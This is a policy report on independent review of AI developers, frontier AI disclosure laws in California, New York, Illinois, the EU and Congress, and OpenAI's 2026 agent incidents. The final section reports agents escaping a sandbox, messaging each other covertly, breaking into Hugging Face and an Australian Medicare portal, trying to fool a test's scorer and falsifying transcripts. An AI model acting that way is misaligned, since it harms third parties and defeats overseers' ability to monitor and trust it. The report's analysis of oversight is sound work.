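Other researchers can still check part of the argument by looking for the same change in the trend among released models, whose test scores are mostly public. Mowshowitz thinks someone who saw only public models could argue that there was one jump, when the first Mythos model arrived, and no lasting change in pace. Including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders can see those models' scores but cannot run the models to confirm them.

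Readers have much less evidence for judging METR's view of the future. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Anthropic's own announcement is even harder to check because it concerns models that do not exist yet.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White refused on the company's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

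Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He conceded that there was a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic has a safety reason for the redactions as well as a commercial one, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was studying. But a parliamentary committee would not use those methods, since it does not build AI models. The remaining risk is that someone leaks the document, which Anthropic could reduce by letting members read it in a secure room. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the company.

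### Terms of earlier reviews

METR has worked under several sets of terms. In 2025 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. On the forum LessWrong, METR's Sato listed what had been left out of the report, including long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that the omissions did not affect the conclusions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement, reposted by backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control.

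| METR's review | What METR saw | What it reported about missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Full and redacted drafts, plus further evidence | METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report | Non-public material, some of it from earlier projects | METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out |
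| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | METR stated that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Greater access did not lead to a fuller public account. The November assessment used some of the most sensitive data and had the most evidence redacted. In the earlier reviews, METR could mostly assure readers that the missing material did not change the overall conclusions.

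METR has also tested safeguards directly. Its *Updates* describe two three-week projects in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers attacked the systems that monitor the companies' internal agents and found new weaknesses in both.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it, so it can examine a company without depending on that company for money or office space. In a 2024 description of its approach, the institute said it planned to publish only some of its results and to leave out proprietary and security-sensitive material. Government review therefore does not necessarily give the public more evidence.

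The institute also depends on companies' cooperation. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing. On December 3 a minister told Parliament that the institute kept strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if companies usually agree to the tests but can refuse.

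### How independent METR is

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer and was free to choose another. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze data. METR has other funding, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it would cooperate more closely with METR and give METR's team access like that of its own employees. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoning. It wanted evaluators who held no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)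 reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that under the standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw.

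Gyges is right that METR has less authority than a bank supervisor, because Anthropic can stop inviting METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But METR's findings appear independent. It called the February evidence inadequate and thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, and Anthropic let it publish both judgments. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

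After the 2025 pilot, METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic supplied most of the data for the November assessment as well, and the small review team could not have checked all of it at the source.

Holding confidential information also makes the reviewer a target for attackers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may discuss an unreleased model, and they must use a codename for it. Earlier that year, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models through METR's account, and attackers later probed METR's systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information.

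Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection to relying on experts who cannot show their evidence. An auditor checks a company's accounts against public accounting rules, but Cotra argues that no comparable rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and a model that scores well on a test of good behavior may only have learned to pass the test. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot find the mistakes in it or develop better standards. Her argument applies especially to the November assessment, because the people who had seen the evidence disagreed about what it meant.

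### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers who study AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use the same service as any customer, and their work can look like abuse. For example, a graduate student measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice might send it thousands of questions designed to draw out bad answers. The company's software may flag and suspend the account. The student may also worry about a lawsuit, because many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards.

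Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find (a *legal safe harbor*), and not to suspend those researchers' accounts for the research (a *technical safe harbor*).

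The technical promise is harder to keep because a company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal posing as one. Longpre and his co-authors suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, or giving suspended users a fair appeal. Either method would stop the company from favoring researchers whose findings it expects to like. The legal promise carries less risk because a court could still later find that someone had not acted in good faith.

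Like the immunity American pilots get for reporting their mistakes, the protection covers only conduct that meets set conditions. It is weaker than the pilots' immunity, because a company can promise not to sue but cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. It also gives researchers no new information. An outsider with a customer account could not have discovered how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving. Safe harbors are most useful for finding faults in products already on sale, where many people with different interests will notice problems that one invited team would miss.

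### Graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, recommends that outside auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security, using secret information where necessary. Because "audit" can mean anything from a short visit to constant inspection, the paper proposes four *AI assurance levels*. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems, at Level 1, to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, at Level 4. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

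Despite its unusual access, METR's November assessment would probably rank near the bottom of this scale on resistance to deception, because it lasted 11 weeks and depended on data from Anthropic. A published grade would make that clear to readers who might otherwise assume that all "independently assessed" claims have had the same scrutiny.

A reader could learn from the grade how thorough the audit was, but without the missing evidence would still have to trust the auditor's judgment on questions where experts disagree. Companies would also have little reason to pay for a more demanding audit unless customers, insurers or investors asked for one or the law required it.

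## Frontier AI disclosure laws in the United States and Europe

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the most advanced AI models hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed bill also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. SB 53, which Newsom signed into law a year later, requires no audits, allows 15 days for most reports and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under the vetoed bill, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing power to train.

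### "Trust but verify"

Newsom had asked three academic leaders to advise the state on what to do instead. Their working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, the state would let AI companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise. It would also require them to publish what they do and give outsiders ways to check it, because the companies have not agreed on what to disclose.

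*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". A state that writes detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones, but a state that waits for proof of harm may act too late. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for later rules. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so the second is partly the designers' view of their own design.

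Bommasani and colleagues named several tools for checking companies' claims, including whistleblower protection, reports of harmful events, and evaluations by third parties with a safe harbor from legal threats. SB 53 adopted the first two but gives outside evaluators neither a safe harbor nor a right of access. The bill does more to require disclosure than to verify it, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as "a very light-touch approach".

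### What companies must publish in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, deals only with *catastrophic risk*. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law would therefore not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice.

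A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum standard. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

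Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an old one. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. If Google released a model above the threshold today without safety results, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it would break California law. But it could still comply by publishing a summary too short for an outside expert to check.

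The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This rule could apply more broadly than the others because it also covers statements outside the required documents.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report four kinds of event to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

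- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

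Only the last of these can be a near miss. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, it could run the model without its safeguards indefinitely, but the company would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt. A developer would also not have to report an agent that escaped onto rented servers for a week, unless the agent hurt someone or had deceived the developer. This limit mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

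The second category has a gap too. If a model gave someone expert help with a chemical attack that killed 40 people, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the attack, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people. American air traffic controllers, by contrast, must report a suspected loss of separation even if both aircraft land safely.

### What the state learns

Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, giving the date, what happened and why it qualifies as a reportable incident. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is required to review only the companies' reports. The Legislature exempted both kinds of company submission from the public records law, saying that publishing them could threaten public safety or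 compromise the response to an incident.

From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. NASA publishes individual pilots' reports without names, but doing the same here would be harder because the law covers so few companies that readers might guess which one was involved. The yearly report could therefore contain little more than a count of incidents.

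Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which can reach $1 million. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If a fired employee shows that the report probably contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who uses it every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

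SB 53 answers part of the 2024 "right to warn" letter, because an employee can now report a danger that breaks no rule. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while speeding up a training run probably does not qualify, and neither does an outside contractor. The engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53, but that does not help if the danger is legal.

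SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors and shareholders, and in some circumstances people who go public. But it covers only reports of legal breaches, so SB 53 better protects safety staff who report dangers that no rule forbids.

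### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

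The EU's AI Act works differently. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
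- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The EU's code of practice requires companies to report a cybersecurity breach sooner than a death, perhaps because a quick warning can still limit the damage. Both deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. Companies that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, must still obey the AI Act and show that they comply in some other way.

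| Law | Main difference | What the regulator sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Frameworks, transparency reports and a yearly summary of incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours to report; a dedicated oversight office | Incident reports and developers' registrations | Frameworks |
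| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Incident reports | Frameworks |
| EU, AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the harm | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where publication helps to assess or reduce risk |

The European regulator receives much more information than the American ones, but the European public may receive less than Californians do. Under the code, a company gives the AI Office its full framework and a detailed report on each model, but publishes summaries only as far as they are needed. In California, a company publishes a redacted version of its framework, and the attorney general does not routinely receive the full text.

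Maximum fines differ even more. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft covered incident reporting, independent verification and whistleblower protection, and would have restricted state laws for three years. In July the two representatives introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

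The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers of developer. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below. The Act's financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
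| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register; report on internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment |

A spending threshold covers companies that build powerful models before they earn much revenue. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would be "large" under the bill but not under SB 53, whose threshold is based only on revenue.

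The bill copies California's four kinds of incident but drops the injury requirement from two of them. A company would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. That leaves a company less discretion than Boeing had over reporting defects. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so companies could disagree about whether an agent that briefly ignored its instructions counts. A company would still not have to report a criminal's misuse of a model unless the misuse caused a catastrophe.

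A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the reports and unredacted copies of everything a company published with redactions. The compliance auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer and would have access to unredacted records, though perhaps only on the company's premises.

The verification organizations would have a harder job than the auditors, who check whether a company followed its own framework. They would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Each organization would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to disclose any material limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

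The developer would still choose its own verifier, but only from licensed organizations, and the Under Secretary could order extra assessments. The standard for precautions is weaker. Precautions are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that predicts enormous benefits could justify a large risk. By contrast, EPA told chemical companies not to weigh economic benefits when deciding whether to report a danger.

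### State laws and whistleblowers under the bill

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, set rules for their own use of AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

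Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its "sweeping preemption" (displacement) of state laws made it harmful overall. The July bill would displace state laws in fewer areas, but without a three-year limit. The displacement would begin immediately, while companies would have up to a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. This could leave states unable to enforce their rules for months before the federal ones took effect. Congress could easily fix this by making the displacement and the federal rules begin on the same day.

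The July bill also dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. An employee could send the Under Secretary a confidential report as a member of the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee if it found out. California's whistleblower protection might survive, because it concerns employees, who fall outside the three areas of state law the bill would displace. But half of it protects people who report violations of SB 53, and that half would have little effect if most of SB 53 no longer applied.

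The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The June draft has not become law either. Any bill that Congress does not pass before early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

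### Nobody checks compliance

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and would depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom also said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

The ban on false statements is a weak deterrent to lying because the attorney general must first find out that a statement is false. The audits that Illinois has since added would help more, but an auditor can check only promises that are definite enough to break, and companies' frameworks contain few of those. The FRONTIER Act would address this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no auditor can do alone.

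CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, opposed adding audits to New York's law because they would bring "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". The cost is a poor argument for companies with $500 million in revenue, because even an audit ten times as large as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic would be a small expense for them. Whether audits make AI safer is still unknown. CCIA also wrote that the EU's code lets companies use internal assessments instead of external ones. The final code does ask for outside evaluators but makes exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a qualified one and found none.

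### The threshold misses capable models

All three American state laws and the FRONTIER Act target the most expensive models, and SB 53 and the federal bill both set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so it is already out of date. The EU presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities justify it.

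The arguments for a high threshold are that it spares small companies and that a company can predict before training whether a model will cross it. A threshold low enough to cover the leading models could still meet both aims. Bommasani and colleagues warned that thresholds would need regular revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 2027, but the Legislature would have to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As companies learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, the bill would cover fewer of the models it was written for.

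### A patchwork of state rules

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a "patchwork" of state regulations. The worry is reasonable in principle, because 50 different definitions of an incident would waste the time of the safety staff who file the reports. So far, though, the states have mostly copied one another. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that New York amended its law in early 2026 to match California's. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center concludes that the three state laws form "a coherent compliance regime".

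A company with an incident that all three states cover could write one report within 72 hours and send it to each state. California would also let a company comply by following a federal reporting rule that the Office of Emergency Services judged at least as strict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, so the number of laws could keep growing. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. A federal law that set a minimum and let states go further would be less uniform, but states could still try out ideas such as Illinois's audits before Congress adopts them.

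### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two of the state's disclosure laws. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it found that California probably could not make online services write reports on how their products might harm children, because this forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a law that made social media companies report how they moderated content such as hate speech.

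An AI company could argue that SB 53 also forces it to give an opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe. Keeping the reports confidential would not fully answer that objection, because the reports on children were not public either. But courts usually let governments require companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about a product, such as a drug's side effects. An incident report that gives a date and a plain description of what happened fits that rule well. The published risk assessments are more open to challenge because they involve judgment, though the state's interest in preventing mass deaths is stronger than its interest in how a website moderates insults. If a court struck down the assessment requirement, the incident reporting requirement could survive, because SB 53 provides that its other parts remain in force.

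## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. California's incident-reporting rule had been in force for about six months, and this was its first serious test. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June, and the Australian government did not find out until September.

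### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and placed the agents in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them off the public internet. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with more safeguards, and others on a stronger research model that it did not plan to release. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat.

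OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of software on OpenAI's research network. OpenAI shut down that copy, told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, and resumed the tests on July 7. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages.

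The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, just over six weeks after the team's first sighting. OpenAI's warning did not reach the company's own leaders. The failure before the crash of TWA Flight 514 was between companies, because United's warning never reached another airline's pilots.

### Who spoke first

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees agents reach the internet | Some OpenAI staff |
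| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent broke in | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are safe | No change |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
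| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports | The public learns of the earlier warnings |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself and had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

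OpenAI found the connection while investigating a separate alert about its own network. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. OpenAI might therefore have discovered its role without the public announcement. It told the public within about a day of learning of its role. But Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server in their records, so OpenAI probably could not have stayed silent for long.

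A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On September 7 the European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a different event, in which agents had taken over a German wiki. Reuters had linked OpenAI to the wiki a few days earlier. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, according to Fortune (2026).

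### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

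About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another joined the exchange, and about 700 took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and his co-authors concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026) in July, had described the attack as a search for the test's answers.

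They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. The changes were small, but the finding matters beyond this attack because developers use such records to monitor their agents.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events from June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warnings in May and the damage agents did to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The investigators also agreed not to examine how the company had responded or what it planned to change. They could describe these terms publicly, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

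OpenAI was forthcoming within those limits. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the team back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. It did not pay the team, though it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

The investigators also wrote that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but a developer that can decline the next inquiry has some influence over the current one. The NTSB, by contrast, can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation.

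Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that there was an "open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it." OpenAI's report partly answers that question. A company has little reason to invent evidence that it missed warnings, so the May and June dates it gives are credible. But METR's team neither saw the report before publication nor checked it, so outsiders cannot tell whether its list of warnings is complete.

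### The Australian Medicare portal

The second incident began when an internal OpenAI agent was asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The following timeline comes mostly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

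| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the United States) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
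| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Albanese said the breach happened on July 18, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The date in the documents is a month earlier and is probably correct.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. The model had read parts of some internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen personal information or patients' records, deleted data, or kept its access. OpenAI later went a little further in a public statement, saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" in activity involving several government departments.

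Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had gained unauthorized access after the site denied it information. He added that the data were not particularly sensitive and had since become public. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

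The two sides mostly agree about the harm, which was small, but differ over what OpenAI owed Australia. OpenAI's email read like an ordinary tip about an insecure website and went to an address for tips from the public. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese called this way of notifying the government "unacceptable". The government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, but a direct call to Australia's cybersecurity officials would have avoided much of that delay.

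OpenAI needed time to find the incident, which turned up in a review of billions of agent runs. The 29 days between August 12 and the email are harder to excuse. Australia's inquiry will also consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. Australian security agencies had not noticed the breach and might never have known about it without OpenAI's email. If the government punishes the company, it should make clear that the penalty is for the intrusion or the delay, not the disclosure, because other developers will be deciding whether to report what they find.

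### Would OpenAI have had to report?

The table applies four sets of rules to both incidents, as if the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act were already in force and the models were large enough for each to apply.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Who would receive a report, and when | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Almost certainly not | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Only as part of an anonymized yearly summary |
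| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not, if read like SB 53 | Probably not | State oversight office, within 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU, AI Act and code | Possibly, because of GPT-5.6 Sol | Doubtful | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | Not normally |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Probably, as a loss of control | Under Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours | Not directly |

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack hurt nobody. The law does provide for incidents before a model's release, since the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use, according to the text on CounselStack.

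The category for deceptive models requires no injury, so it was the only one that might have applied. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in the wording that FindLaw reproduces. That exclusion is narrower than KQED reported when it said the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so agents that falsified their own transcripts might have met part of the definition.

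OpenAI could have replied that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company, and that they had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state's conclusion is defensible, but Snow announced it 16 days before METR's team published its findings about the transcripts.

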